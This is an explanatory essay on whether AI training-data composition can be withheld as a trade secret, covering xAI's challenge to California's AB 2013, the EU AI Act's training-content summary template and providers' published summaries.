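# Trade secrecy as an objection to disclosing AI training data

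## When information about training data counts as a trade secret

Companies that build large AI models seldom publish a full account of their training data. Authors, publishers and other rights-holders (owners of copyright or a related right) want to know whether a developer copied their works, and researchers and regulators have questions about bias, privacy and safety. Developers often answer that the composition of a training dataset is a trade secret. Composition here means which sources the dataset draws on, how much data comes from each, the proportions in which the developer mixes them, and how the developer cleans the data.

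A trade secret is, roughly, information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. No office registers or examines trade secrets. If there is a dispute, a company has to show a court that its information meets the legal test.

### The legal tests

Companies that invoke the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 rely on the US federal definition of a trade secret in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3). It covers almost any kind of business or technical information, including compilations and methods, on two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the comparison was with what "the public" knew. Congress changed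 it to what is known by people who could profit from the information. Most of the public could not name a large web archive, but under the current definition that does not help a developer if the engineers at every rival company can.

California's definition (section 3426.1(d) in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*) has much the same two conditions but leaves out the words about what a rival could readily find out. On its face, this makes the state test a little easier to meet for a data source that rivals could find but have not noticed.

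The European Union's test comes from *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive. Information qualifies as a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Recital 14, in the directive's explanatory preamble, excludes trivial information and ties the definition to a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality.

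Both American and European law allow a rival to discover the same information independently or work it out by studying a product, so a trade secret does not give its holder a monopoly. In the EU, however, a contract can rule out such reverse engineering.

### How public sources can make a secret

A developer that trains on Wikipedia, court judgments and a public web archive cannot claim any of the three as its trade secret, but the way it selects and combines them may qualify. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, allows a compilation of public information to qualify even if "every individual portion" of it is generally known, as long as the parts are combined in a novel way. Under the Directive, secrecy similarly depends on whether people in the field know the information "in the precise configuration and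 assembly of its components".

A combination of publicly available sources can be a trade secret in the same way as a cake recipe, where every ingredient is in the shops and the baker's secret is the amounts and the steps. The combination has to be novel, so an obvious mix of obvious sources isn't protected. Naming one ingredient also reveals little, since a baker who admits to using flour has kept the recipe about as secret as it was before. Disclosure is therefore a matter of degree, and most of the argument over training data is about how many sources a company can name before a competitor can work out the combination.

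### The developers' argument

*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is one of the fullest statements of the developers' case. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, filed it on 16 January 2026 to ask a federal court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. That law, in force since the start of the year, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. xAI bases its constitutional claims on a factual account of why the composition of those datasets is worth keeping secret.

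xAI argues in its motion that a model is only as good as its data, so companies spend heavily on finding good data, preferably data their competitors are not using. It gives legal text as an example. Many developers would take it from the websites of federal and state courts, but some might get distinct material from less obvious sources, such as the legal information site Justia or the Government Publishing Office. Others might assemble a private dataset, such as a collection of briefs on common legal questions. If xAI named its sources, it argues, competitors would immediately acquire whichever ones they lacked.

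xAI makes the same claim for three other kinds of information. The size of its datasets would let a competitor see what it is missing and fill the gap. The mixture (how much comes from public and how much from non-public sources, and how the company balances text, images and audio) would help a competitor copy Grok or improve its own training. The cleaning methods would show which data the company thinks does most for performance. As evidence that the datasets are valuable, the motion points to Grok's benchmark results, which it describes as consistently at the top although xAI started later than many competitors.

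The motion describes specific secrecy measures. All employees sign confidentiality provisions. The company stores datasets in places known only to staff who need them, limits access by role and project length, runs security alerts and simulated break-ins, and encourages employees to report unauthorised access. If this description is accurate, the requirement of reasonable steps looks easier to meet than the requirement that the protected information be unknown to competitors and valuable for that reason.

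### Why secrecy, and not patents or copyright

AI companies have few legal protections besides trade secrecy. Musser (2026) reviews the alternatives in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. Copyright requires a human author, but a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) come from a mathematical process. A patent requires an invention that is more than an abstract idea and specific enough to define in an application, and a description of a new algorithm may not qualify. Progress in AI comes largely from better data curation, more computing power, management and know-how. Hardly any of that can be patented, but trade secret law covers all of it. In Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, attorneys also attribute the popularity of trade secret lawsuits in the industry to the scarcity of other protection and to fierce competition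 for engineers.

Unlike a patent, though, a trade secret loses its protection once it is published. Musser adds that outsiders can learn a good deal from a model without any disclosure. They can train a cheaper model to imitate its outputs, or probe it with chosen inputs to test whether particular data was part of its training. He treats this as a reason for companies to guard what they have left. But if a competitor can find out by lawful testing that a dataset contains a given source, the claim that the source is secret gets weaker, at least under the federal wording. How much weaker depends on how reliable the tests are.

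Musser also raises a security argument that xAI's motion does not use. Data poisoning means planting manipulated material where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the resulting model misbehaves. Even fairly general information about how a company gathers its data could help an attacker choose a target. This is a serious reason to be careful about disclosing the details of collection, but it fits poorly with trade secret law, because the legal tests depend on commercial value and an attacker is not a competitor. It is also a weak reason not to name the public web as a source, since any attacker would assume that. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that disclosure can also help security, because outside researchers who know a model's sources can judge how exposed it is to poisoning.

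### Where the argument is weak

According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". The company argued that the differences matter, but it did not allege that its own datasets were unique, notably larger or smaller than others, or cleaned in a distinctive way. The lack of such allegations counted against it when a federal judge refused the injunction in March 2026.

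The legal-text example has a similar problem. The motion describes what "some" developers may do without stating that xAI does it. The Government Publishing Office is not an obscure source either. It publishes the official text of the United States Code, so anyone building a legal dataset would probably check its website early. A stronger version of xAI's argument is that its choice of source is the secret, because everyone knows the site exists but competitors don't know that xAI tried it and found it useful. But the name alone would reveal only that xAI used the site. To learn that it was useful, a competitor would need to know how much weight xAI gave it.

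Much the same applies to the size of the training data. A competitor can learn how big the effort was from a single total, but it can learn which material it lacks only if the company breaks that total down by source.

Hattingh separates the general fact that a company cleans its data from the specific method it uses. Suppose xAI has found a new rule of thumb for filtering data that gets a model to some level of ability more cheaply. It can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. He assumes that xAI does have valuable secrets about how to use data, which seems fair, but doubts that a high-level summary would reveal them. He also grants that outsiders cannot easily judge this while the information stays hidden. However, xAI posted a short summary in December 2025 and told the court that it reveals no trade secrets, so by xAI's own account, disclosure at some level of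 detail does no harm.

Whether a developer copied a work is a separate question from how the developer used it, and an author usually wants to know the former. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the California law, objects that xAI is treating personal data and copyrighted works obtained from others as its own proprietary information. This overstates xAI's motion, which claims secrecy in information about its datasets, not ownership of the works inside them. Still, the objection has some merit. The fact that a company copied a particular novel concerns the novelist's property as well as the company's methods, and if every competitor also has the novel, it is hard to see what commercial advantage that fact gives anyone.

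### Secrecy about unlawful conduct

None of the three definitions expressly excludes information because it concerns unlawful conduct, such as a developer's hidden, illegal copying of works. Read literally, the federal definition might even cover the fact of that copying, because a rights-holder who learned of it could sue for damages and so get economic value from the disclosure. The Directive gives a court a stronger basis for refusing protection, because an interest in not being found out is hard to call a legitimate interest in confidentiality. But that phrase comes from a recital, and recitals guide how a directive is interpreted but aren't binding on their own.

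The exceptions to trade secret protection are clearer. Under Article 5 of the European Union Directive, courts must dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest, or who acted to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises. Copyright is presumably such an interest, though the text does not mention it.

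The American exception is narrower. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code gives immunity to individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or who include it in a court filing under seal. It does not protect an engineer who gives a list of pirated books to a newspaper.

All of these rules protect the person who discloses, but none requires a developer to tell an author anything. That duty has to come from another law. Article 1(2)(b) of the Directive preserves EU and national rules that require disclosure in the public interest, even of trade secrets. So in Europe, calling information a trade secret does not by itself defeat a disclosure law, although recital 107 of the EU's AI Act does take trade secrets into account for training content. In the United States, xAI argues that the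 Constitution requires compensation when a law destroys a trade secret.

### One dataset at four levels of detail

Whether information about training data counts as a trade secret depends largely on how specific the disclosure is. In an invented example, a company trains a chatbot for home repair on a dataset of 1,000 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A public web archive supplies 900 billion, a well-known repair forum 40 billion, and old manuals in a plumbers' association's archive 10 billion. The other 50 billion are synthetic, meaning that another model wrote them. The company runs the forum posts through training twice and the manuals five times. A woman who wrote a boiler manual in 1998 would like to know whether the dataset includes it.

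| Level of detail | What the company publishes | What a rival learns | What the author learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | "Web pages, forum posts, manuals, synthetic text" | Almost nothing it would not have guessed | Her manual might be included |
| Named source | The web archive, the forum and the association, by name | One real lead, the association's archive | Where to look; if the association holds her manual, its inclusion is likely |
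| Sizes and proportions | The token counts and the number of passes | How much the company values each source | How much manuals matter to the model, but nothing about hers |
| List of works | Every web address and every manual by title | The exact contents, enough to start rebuilding the collection | Yes or no |

The trade-secret claim is very weak for categories of sources, but named sources are harder to judge. Competitors already know about the web archive and the forum, so naming them reveals little, but a competitor who saw the plumbers' association named could contact it to seek the same data. xAI makes the same argument about legal text, whose sources are less obscure. The source's name is also what an author most needs to start looking for their work. xAI has fought over whether developers must go beyond categories and name sources. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing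 AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI asks in its complaint whether "the Internet" is a sufficient answer or whether a developer must write "state and federal court websites".

A competitor gains most, relative to the author, from learning sizes and proportions. The manuals are 1% of the stock, but the company uses them five times and the forum posts twice. The model therefore trains on 1,080 billion tokens in all, and 50 billion of those, about 4.6%, come from manuals. The increase from 1% to 4.6% reflects the company's judgement about what works, probably reached through expensive experiments, and is the closest thing in the example to a recipe. It does not help the author find her book, although her lawyer might want the figure when negotiating a fee.

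The full list answers the author's question, but a competitor could also learn a good deal from it. The competitor could estimate the size of each source by counting entries, though it could not see the five passes or the cleaning rules. The author needs only one line of the list. The company could answer her about a single title without publishing the rest or, if she sued, show the list to her lawyers under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it.

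## The European Union's public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The provider is whoever puts the model on the EU market. Providers must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so the template largely determines how much detail the public gets.

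Under recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. But it should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. The recital suggests listing the main datasets, such as large databases or archives, and describing the other sources in prose. These aims conflict for anyone concerned with a particular work, because a summary can cover every type of source without mentioning that work.

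The regulator can see much more than the public. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* that providers must also maintain detailed technical documentation and share information with regulators. Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to cover the provenance of the data, the number of data points, and how the provider selected, cleaned and filtered them. The AI Office can request this documentation but must keep it confidential. That protects the provider's methods but does little to help authors, since the AI Office does not check whether a model's training data included specific works.

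### What each side asked for

The European AI Office ran a consultation from July to September 2024 and received over 430 responses. *Template for summary of training data* (2025), the office's presentation to a working group on copyright, summarises them. Industry respondents argued that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities or harm their competitive position, and wanted a broad interpretation of trade secrets. They opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, the precise composition of the data in percentages, specific methods of treating data, model architecture and legal advice.

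Rights-holders and non-governmental organisations asked for work-by-work disclosure of everything a provider used to train and test a model. They argued that trade secrecy should not block information people need to enforce their rights. They also wanted regulatory oversight and public information about whether each source was lawful.

In June 2024, before the Commission adopted its template, the European digital policy think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation published their own, with an accompanying policy brief, *Sufficiently detailed?* (2024). A contributor to that draft, writing in Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, praised it for addressing both the necessary trade-offs and the public's questions. It was much more demanding than the Commission's template. Open Future later complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the official template accepts broad ranges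 instead of precise figures for size, composition and provenance.

The AI Office told the working group that providers should "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". This principle is reasonable, but it doesn't define an ingredient, which could be a broad category such as "manuals" or the name of the archive that supplied them.

### The template, source by source

The European Commission published the final template on 24 July 2025, with a notice explaining its choices, as *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* that it largely follows the structure of the AI Office's earlier proposals. The final template keeps the proposals' headings but omits much of the detail under them.

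| Type of source | January 2025 draft | July 2025 template |
|---|---|---|
| All data together | Size for each kind of content (text, images, audio, video) | One of three broad size bands for each kind |
| Public datasets | Total size; names of datasets above 5% of this category | Names of datasets above 3% of public data of the same kind; general description of the rest |
| Data licensed by rights-holders | Total size for each kind | Whether there are any licences, and for which kinds of content |
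| Other private datasets | Total size; names of datasets above 5% of this category | Names of the main datasets only if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Total size; crawlers; top 10% of domains for each kind | Crawlers, dates and types of site; top 10% of domains across all kinds |
| User data | Total size; list of the provider's services | Whether the provider used any; general description of the services |
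| Synthetic data | Total size; name of the model that produced it | Name of the model if it is on the market; information about any other model |

The size bands are very wide. For text, a provider ticks less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion, so the middle band alone covers a 10,000-fold range. The bands for images are divided at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The draft would have let a competitor add up the sizes and work out what share of the text was licensed, scraped or synthetic. The final version makes that impossible, and the Commission confirms in its notice that it does not require the "exact mix and composition" of sources. This is probably the Commission's easiest concession to defend, because an author who wants to know whether her book was used has little use for proportions.

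The rule for public datasets is stricter than in the draft. A provider must name a dataset, and link to it if possible, if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that kind. The Commission reasons that information about a public dataset is already public. A provider with 10 trillion tokens of public text could still use a collection of nearly three million books without naming it, assuming each book has 75,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens.

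When a provider scrapes websites itself, the template requires it to name its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), describe how they handle paywalls and opt-out signals, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. For 500,000 scraped domains, a larger company would list 50,000 and a small or medium-sized one 1,000. The Commission justifies this difference by the burden on smaller firms, not by secrecy.

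The domain list does not cover pages from an archive such as Common Crawl, a free public copy of much of the web. The template treats snapshots of Common Crawl as public datasets, so a provider names the archive and need not list its domains. A website's owner can search the archive for her pages, but only if she knows which snapshot the provider used.

The template covers user data only briefly and synthetic data in slightly more detail. If a provider trained on the output of an unreleased model, it may also have to describe that model's training data, since it could otherwise avoid disclosure by passing protected works through another model first. A residual category covers all other data, such as books the provider digitised itself, and requires only a prose description.

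The Commission's two concessions on private data are harder to defend. It asks for little about licensed data on the grounds that the rights-holders are parties to the contracts and so already have the information. A publisher that signs a licence does have it, but the authors it publishes may not, and neither may a competing publisher trying to work out what a licence is worth. For other private datasets, a provider must give names only if they are already publicly known. This follows the logic of trade secrecy without applying its test, since nobody has to show that a withheld name has commercial value or that the provider took reasonable steps to protect it.

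The invented home-repair company from the previous section illustrates how this affects authors. Its 1,000 billion tokens fall in the middle band. It would name the public web archive, and also the repair forum if it scraped the site itself and the forum ranked high enough among its domains. Suppose it also bought the plumbers' association's archive without a licence from the authors, and the deal is not public. The January draft would have required the company to name the archive, because it would have been the only dataset in its category and so well above the 5% threshold. The final template lets the company write "manuals in English, protected by copyright" instead. That description doesn't identify the archive to competitors or to the woman who wrote the boiler manual.

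The Commission does not require a list of individual works, the rights-holders' main demand, on the grounds that it would go beyond the "summary" that Article 53(1)(d) asks for. Trade secrecy explains why the level of detail varies between types of source, but not why the list was left out. A legislature that wanted a list could therefore change the Act's wording without first having to decide that the list contains no secrets.

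### The case for naming works

Rights-holders argue that they cannot enforce or license a right without knowing who has used the work. The Commission largely accepts this, and its notice describes information about training content as necessary for the fundamental rights to intellectual property and to an effective remedy. The disagreement is over how specific the information has to be.

A domain name often isn't specific enough to show whether a particular work was used. A novel usually has no website of its own, and a developer who copied it may have taken it from a site the novelist has never heard of. A songwriter who finds a large video platform on the list learns only that the provider took something from it. The list works best for a newspaper, which publishes on its own domain and owns most of what is there. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*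 concludes that the template may fall short for people who want to identify and license specific works.

Some rights-holders also suspect that developers use secrecy to hide infringement. Orr (2026) gives some support to this in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, arguing that copyright lawsuits have given developers an incentive to be opaque. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep its sources secret whether or not a competitor would want them. A developer's reluctance to disclose a source is therefore poor evidence that the source is commercially valuable, though the trade-secret claim may still be true, since both motives can be real.

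Developers generally object, as they did in the consultation, that a detailed account of training data helps competitors and attackers. This objection is much stronger against publishing a list of every work than against answering a question about a single work. The Commission seems to have recognized this, because it recommends a procedure for individual questions. If a domain is not on the published list, a rights-holder can ask whether the provider scraped protected content from it and used it for training, and the provider should answer in good faith. However, the procedure is voluntary, and it covers domains, so it would not help a novelist who does not know which site her book came from.

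The Commission also points to mediation and to existing remedies, such as Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. Under that article, a court can order a party to supply information once infringement proceedings have begun. Rights-holders therefore need enough evidence to start a case before they can use Article 8, and their original complaint was that they lacked this evidence.

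### What providers have published

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, and the AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Open Future warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that providers might present new models as updates of old ones to get the longer deadline.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the first systematic study of the summaries, found very few. The researchers searched in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They assessed four summaries from smaller or more open developers and a similar document from Microsoft, scoring each on 242 criteria grouped under transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can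 find it and act on it).

The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. It answered a question about whether Microsoft had used public data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers were not sure that Microsoft intended the document as its public summary.

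These scores mostly measure how well a provider filled in the form. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored 95% for usefulness after reporting that it used only licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. The researchers also counted optional fields as mandatory, so a provider can do everything the law requires and still get a middling grade.

Far more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin research group behind the study, reports an average grade of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl but not the version they used. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for scraped domains. Some providers, including Mistral, did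 not name their crawlers, so website owners cannot block them by name. Some wording was too loose to rely on, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content.

The missing domains matter most for the trade-secret argument. Orr notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, so the requirement to list domains ought to apply to them. The Commission had already weighed trade secrets when it settled on the top 10%, although the companies could argue with some merit that a list ranked by size would reveal which sites they value. The Commission's notice allows gaps where an older model's records are missing or very hard to retrieve, but makes no similar allowance for information that a provider considers secret.

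The lab also found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. The omission may be innocent in some cases, because lawsuits tend to concern older models, whose summaries are not due until 2027. Maynard similarly argues in *EU AI Act training transparency* that most developers without a summary are waiting for the 2027 deadline, and that having filed one mainly shows that a company released a model recently or wants to look open.

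By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that the lab thought should have one. The lab gave its highest grades mostly to developers with a policy of openness, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. For transparency, OpenAI's and Google's summaries got C+, Anthropic's got C or C+, and Meta's got C. For usefulness, Google's got C and the other three companies' got D+. In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published summaries.

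An open developer gives up little by filling in the form well, so its high grade doesn't show that disclosure would be harmless for a company that competes on its data. The commercial developers near the top are better evidence: Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, got an A+ for transparency, and Nvidia got a B for its Nemotron 3 models. At least some companies with competitors can evidently answer most of the template's questions.

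Orr doubts that finer detail would be enough to hold developers to account. A list of what is in a dataset does not explain why it is there, and nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers choose pages. He would like developers to disclose how and why they select data. For research on bias, he is probably right, though an author who wants to know whether a company used her book does not need this information. It is also the information developers have the best claim to keep secret, because competitors could copy a method for choosing pages.

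### Enforcement and proposals for a stricter rule

The Commission has begun to use its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The Office has also opened a complaint tool. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These included developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

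Companies must answer the Commission's requests for information. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding. The Commission can also order corrective measures and fine a provider that breaks the rules themselves up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far, the Commission appears to be pressing companies that published nothing. The AI Office will face a harder test in deciding whether a summary without a domain list is incomplete. If it decides that such a summary is incomplete, a provider that objects on secrecy grounds would have to explain why the Commission's own compromise is not protective enough.

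Even perfect compliance would not give rights-holders the list of works they asked for. A European Parliament report on copyright and generative AI, led by the German member Axel Voss, calls for itemised disclosure of the protected works used in training. It also calls for a presumption that a developer used a work if the developer has not met its transparency duties. The report is a request to the Commission and does not change the law.

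Public itemised disclosure would face the trade-secret objection. A rebuttable presumption of use might avoid much of the conflict. The home-repair company could keep the name of its archive secret, but if the author of the boiler manual sued, the company would have to prove that it had not used her manual. It could do that by showing its records to the court in confidence.

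## California's training data law and xAI's challenge to it

California's AB 2013 lists topics for developers to cover but leaves them to work out how much to write about each one, whereas the European Commission's template fixes how much detail a provider must give about each type of source. A developer must post this "high-level summary" on its own website before it offers a generative AI system to Californians or substantially updates one. The law covers free and paid systems, applies to companies of any size, and reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

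### What the law requires

The summary must cover 12 topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints the list from the federal court ruling in xAI's lawsuit. In its motion to block the law, xAI treated some of the topics as more sensitive than others.

| Topics in AB 2013 | xAI's position in its motion |
|---|---|
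| Sources or owners of the datasets; how the datasets serve the system's purpose; number of data points; types of data; whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | An answer would reveal trade secrets |
| Whether the datasets include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material; personal information; aggregate consumer information; whether and why the developer cleaned the data; whether it used synthetic data | An answer would reveal trade secrets if it had to go beyond "yes" or "no" |
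| When the developer collected the data; when it first used the data | No specific claim |

None of the topics in the law requires a list of works or the proportions of the training mixture. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range, and estimate it for datasets that keep changing. A competitor could work out rough proportions only if the developer had to give a separate figure for each dataset, and the law's wording doesn't clearly require that.

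The most contested topic is "sources or owners". The invented home-repair company could satisfy the EU template by describing its private archive as "manuals in English, protected by copyright". On a natural reading, California's law would also require it to name the plumbers' association, which is plainly the source of the archive and probably its owner. The author of the boiler manual would then know where to look. She would learn much less from the copyright topic, because almost any developer that trains on the open web has to answer yes.

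The law exempts three kinds of system: those used solely for security and integrity, those used solely to operate aircraft, and those developed for national security or defence and available only to federal bodies. xAI argues that these exemptions prove California knew the information was valuable. The exemptions seem better explained by concerns about safety and national security, since none of them protects the developer of a commercial chatbot from competitors.

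AB 2013 has no procedure for a developer to mark part of its disclosure as confidential, and it sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, a state Assembly committee analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely route for enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor compliance.

### What developers have posted

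OpenAI's summary covers all its systems and divides their data into a few broad groups: public material, synthetic data, and whatever partners, users and human trainers have supplied. OpenAI dates the start of its collecting to about 2018. The groups in xAI's summary are just as broad, and include public internet data and third-party material. CAIDP lists Anthropic among the companies that have posted a summary.

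OpenAI and xAI have largely responded by disclosing categories of data, from which competitors and authors can learn very little. Popular AI suggests that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings might at best get a source and a range of dates to check. It is still unclear whether a category such as "public internet data" satisfies a law that requires companies to disclose "sources or owners", and much of xAI's lawsuit depends on the answer.

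### The argument that disclosure is a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. To challenge AB 2013 on this ground, xAI must first show that information about its datasets is property. It relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. The case concerned data that pesticide companies had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency. As Musser explains, the Court held that the agency could not use a company's data to approve competitors' products without compensation, at least for a period when the statute had promised secrecy.

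xAI then argues that the essence of a trade secret is the right to exclude others from it, and that publication ends this right permanently. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a regulation which appropriates an owner's right to exclude is automatically a taking, so that a court need not weigh its costs and benefits. AB 2013 offers no compensation, so xAI concludes that California cannot enforce it against the company.

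Musser thinks a different automatic rule matters for trade secrets, one that applies when regulation eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. Whether it applies here depends largely on what counts as the property. The dataset would keep some of its value, because xAI could still train models on it after publishing a summary. xAI argues that the property is the secret information about the dataset, which publication would destroy completely. *Monsanto* gives this view some support, because the Court said a trade secret's value lies in the competitive advantage that comes from exclusive access.

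If neither automatic rule applies, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978): how much the law upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, how much economic harm it does, and the character of the government's action. xAI argues that all three favour it. It began developing models in early 2023, before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and says it expected state and federal law to protect its secrets. It argues that disclosure would let competitors copy its models, and that the law would mainly benefit those competitors because consumers care about how a model performs and lack the expertise to judge it by its data.

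The argument about expectations gets weaker with each new model. According to the motion, xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025, after the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. When xAI chose data for those models after the signing, it knew it would have to publish a summary. The argument is stronger for Grok-1, which xAI released in November 2023.

### Two precedents on compelled disclosure

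The best precedent for xAI is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. Musser describes it as the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication completely destroyed the property right. The other would have reserved the rule on total destruction of property for land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

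According to xAI's motion, the court in *Reilly* also considered the economic harm potentially "tremendous" because the disclosures would make it much easier to reverse engineer the companies' secrets. This helps xAI because a disclosure may then be a taking even if it leaves a competitor with some work to do. But a category such as "third-party data" is not specific to a product the way a tobacco formula is, so *Reilly* supports xAI only if AB 2013 requires something closer to a formula.

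Unlike *Reilly*, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) binds courts in California. In that case, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain their prices. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) opposes the ruling and urged the Supreme Court to take up the case. According to the brief, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the law might force companies to disclose trade secrets, but held that they had no reasonable expectation of keeping them secret because they had chosen to work in a "highly regulated" industry. xAI warns that states could use the same reasoning to demand its training data or Coca-Cola's formula.

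AI was not a highly regulated industry in early 2023, so xAI has a fair basis for distinguishing its case from *Stolfi*. xAI also argues that Oregon's law is narrower because it calls for a case-by-case decision on whether the public needs the information, whereas AB 2013 requires the same disclosures from everyone. California could weaken this second argument by adding a case-by-case decision to AB 2013.

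### The ruling of March 2026

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. To get one, a challenger must show that it is likely to win.

California argued that xAI lacked standing, meaning a concrete enough stake to bring the case. PPC Land reports that the judge disagreed, because xAI had posted a limited summary and clearly did not want to disclose more, and the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026) describes a filing from two days before the ruling, in which xAI complained that the state had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law against the company.

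xAI's takings argument failed at the first step because the company did not identify its trade secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in its field, as the Ninth Circuit requires. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but he wrote that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). He could not tell from these whether xAI itself had a secret that the law would expose.

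A company may not have to reveal its secret publicly to meet this requirement, because it can ask the court to let it file the details under seal. xAI could have told the judge in confidence which sources it believes its competitors lack and what it gained from using them. The ruling leaves xAI free to do so later, and better evidence could change the result.

xAI's own summary also complicates its claim. The footnote in which xAI tells the court that the summary reveals no trade secrets also warns of a material risk that California will find it insufficient. If the summary does satisfy the law, the law takes nothing from xAI. If it does not, xAI has to show what else California would require and which secret that would reveal. The footnote therefore shows that categories are harmless to xAI, but not that named sources would be.

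California has also avoided committing itself. Its lawyers say that AB 2013 threatens no trade secrets because it requires only high-level descriptions, but the state had not assured xAI that the company's high-level description was enough. Such an assurance would have resolved most of the takings dispute, but it would have required the state to accept summaries from which the public learns very little.

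### Free speech and vagueness

xAI's free-speech claim matters for secrecy because it doesn't depend on proving that a trade secret exists. A company that cannot show that its list of sources has commercial value can still argue that the First Amendment protects its choice not to publish the list.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Commercial speech gets less protection, under one of two tests named after Supreme Court cases. Under *Central Hudson*, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. *Zauderer* allows the state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest, unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome. Lawfare describes *Zauderer*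 as the most permissive test, and most disclosure laws survive it. PPC Land's report of the ruling mistakenly calls *Zauderer* the stricter of the two.

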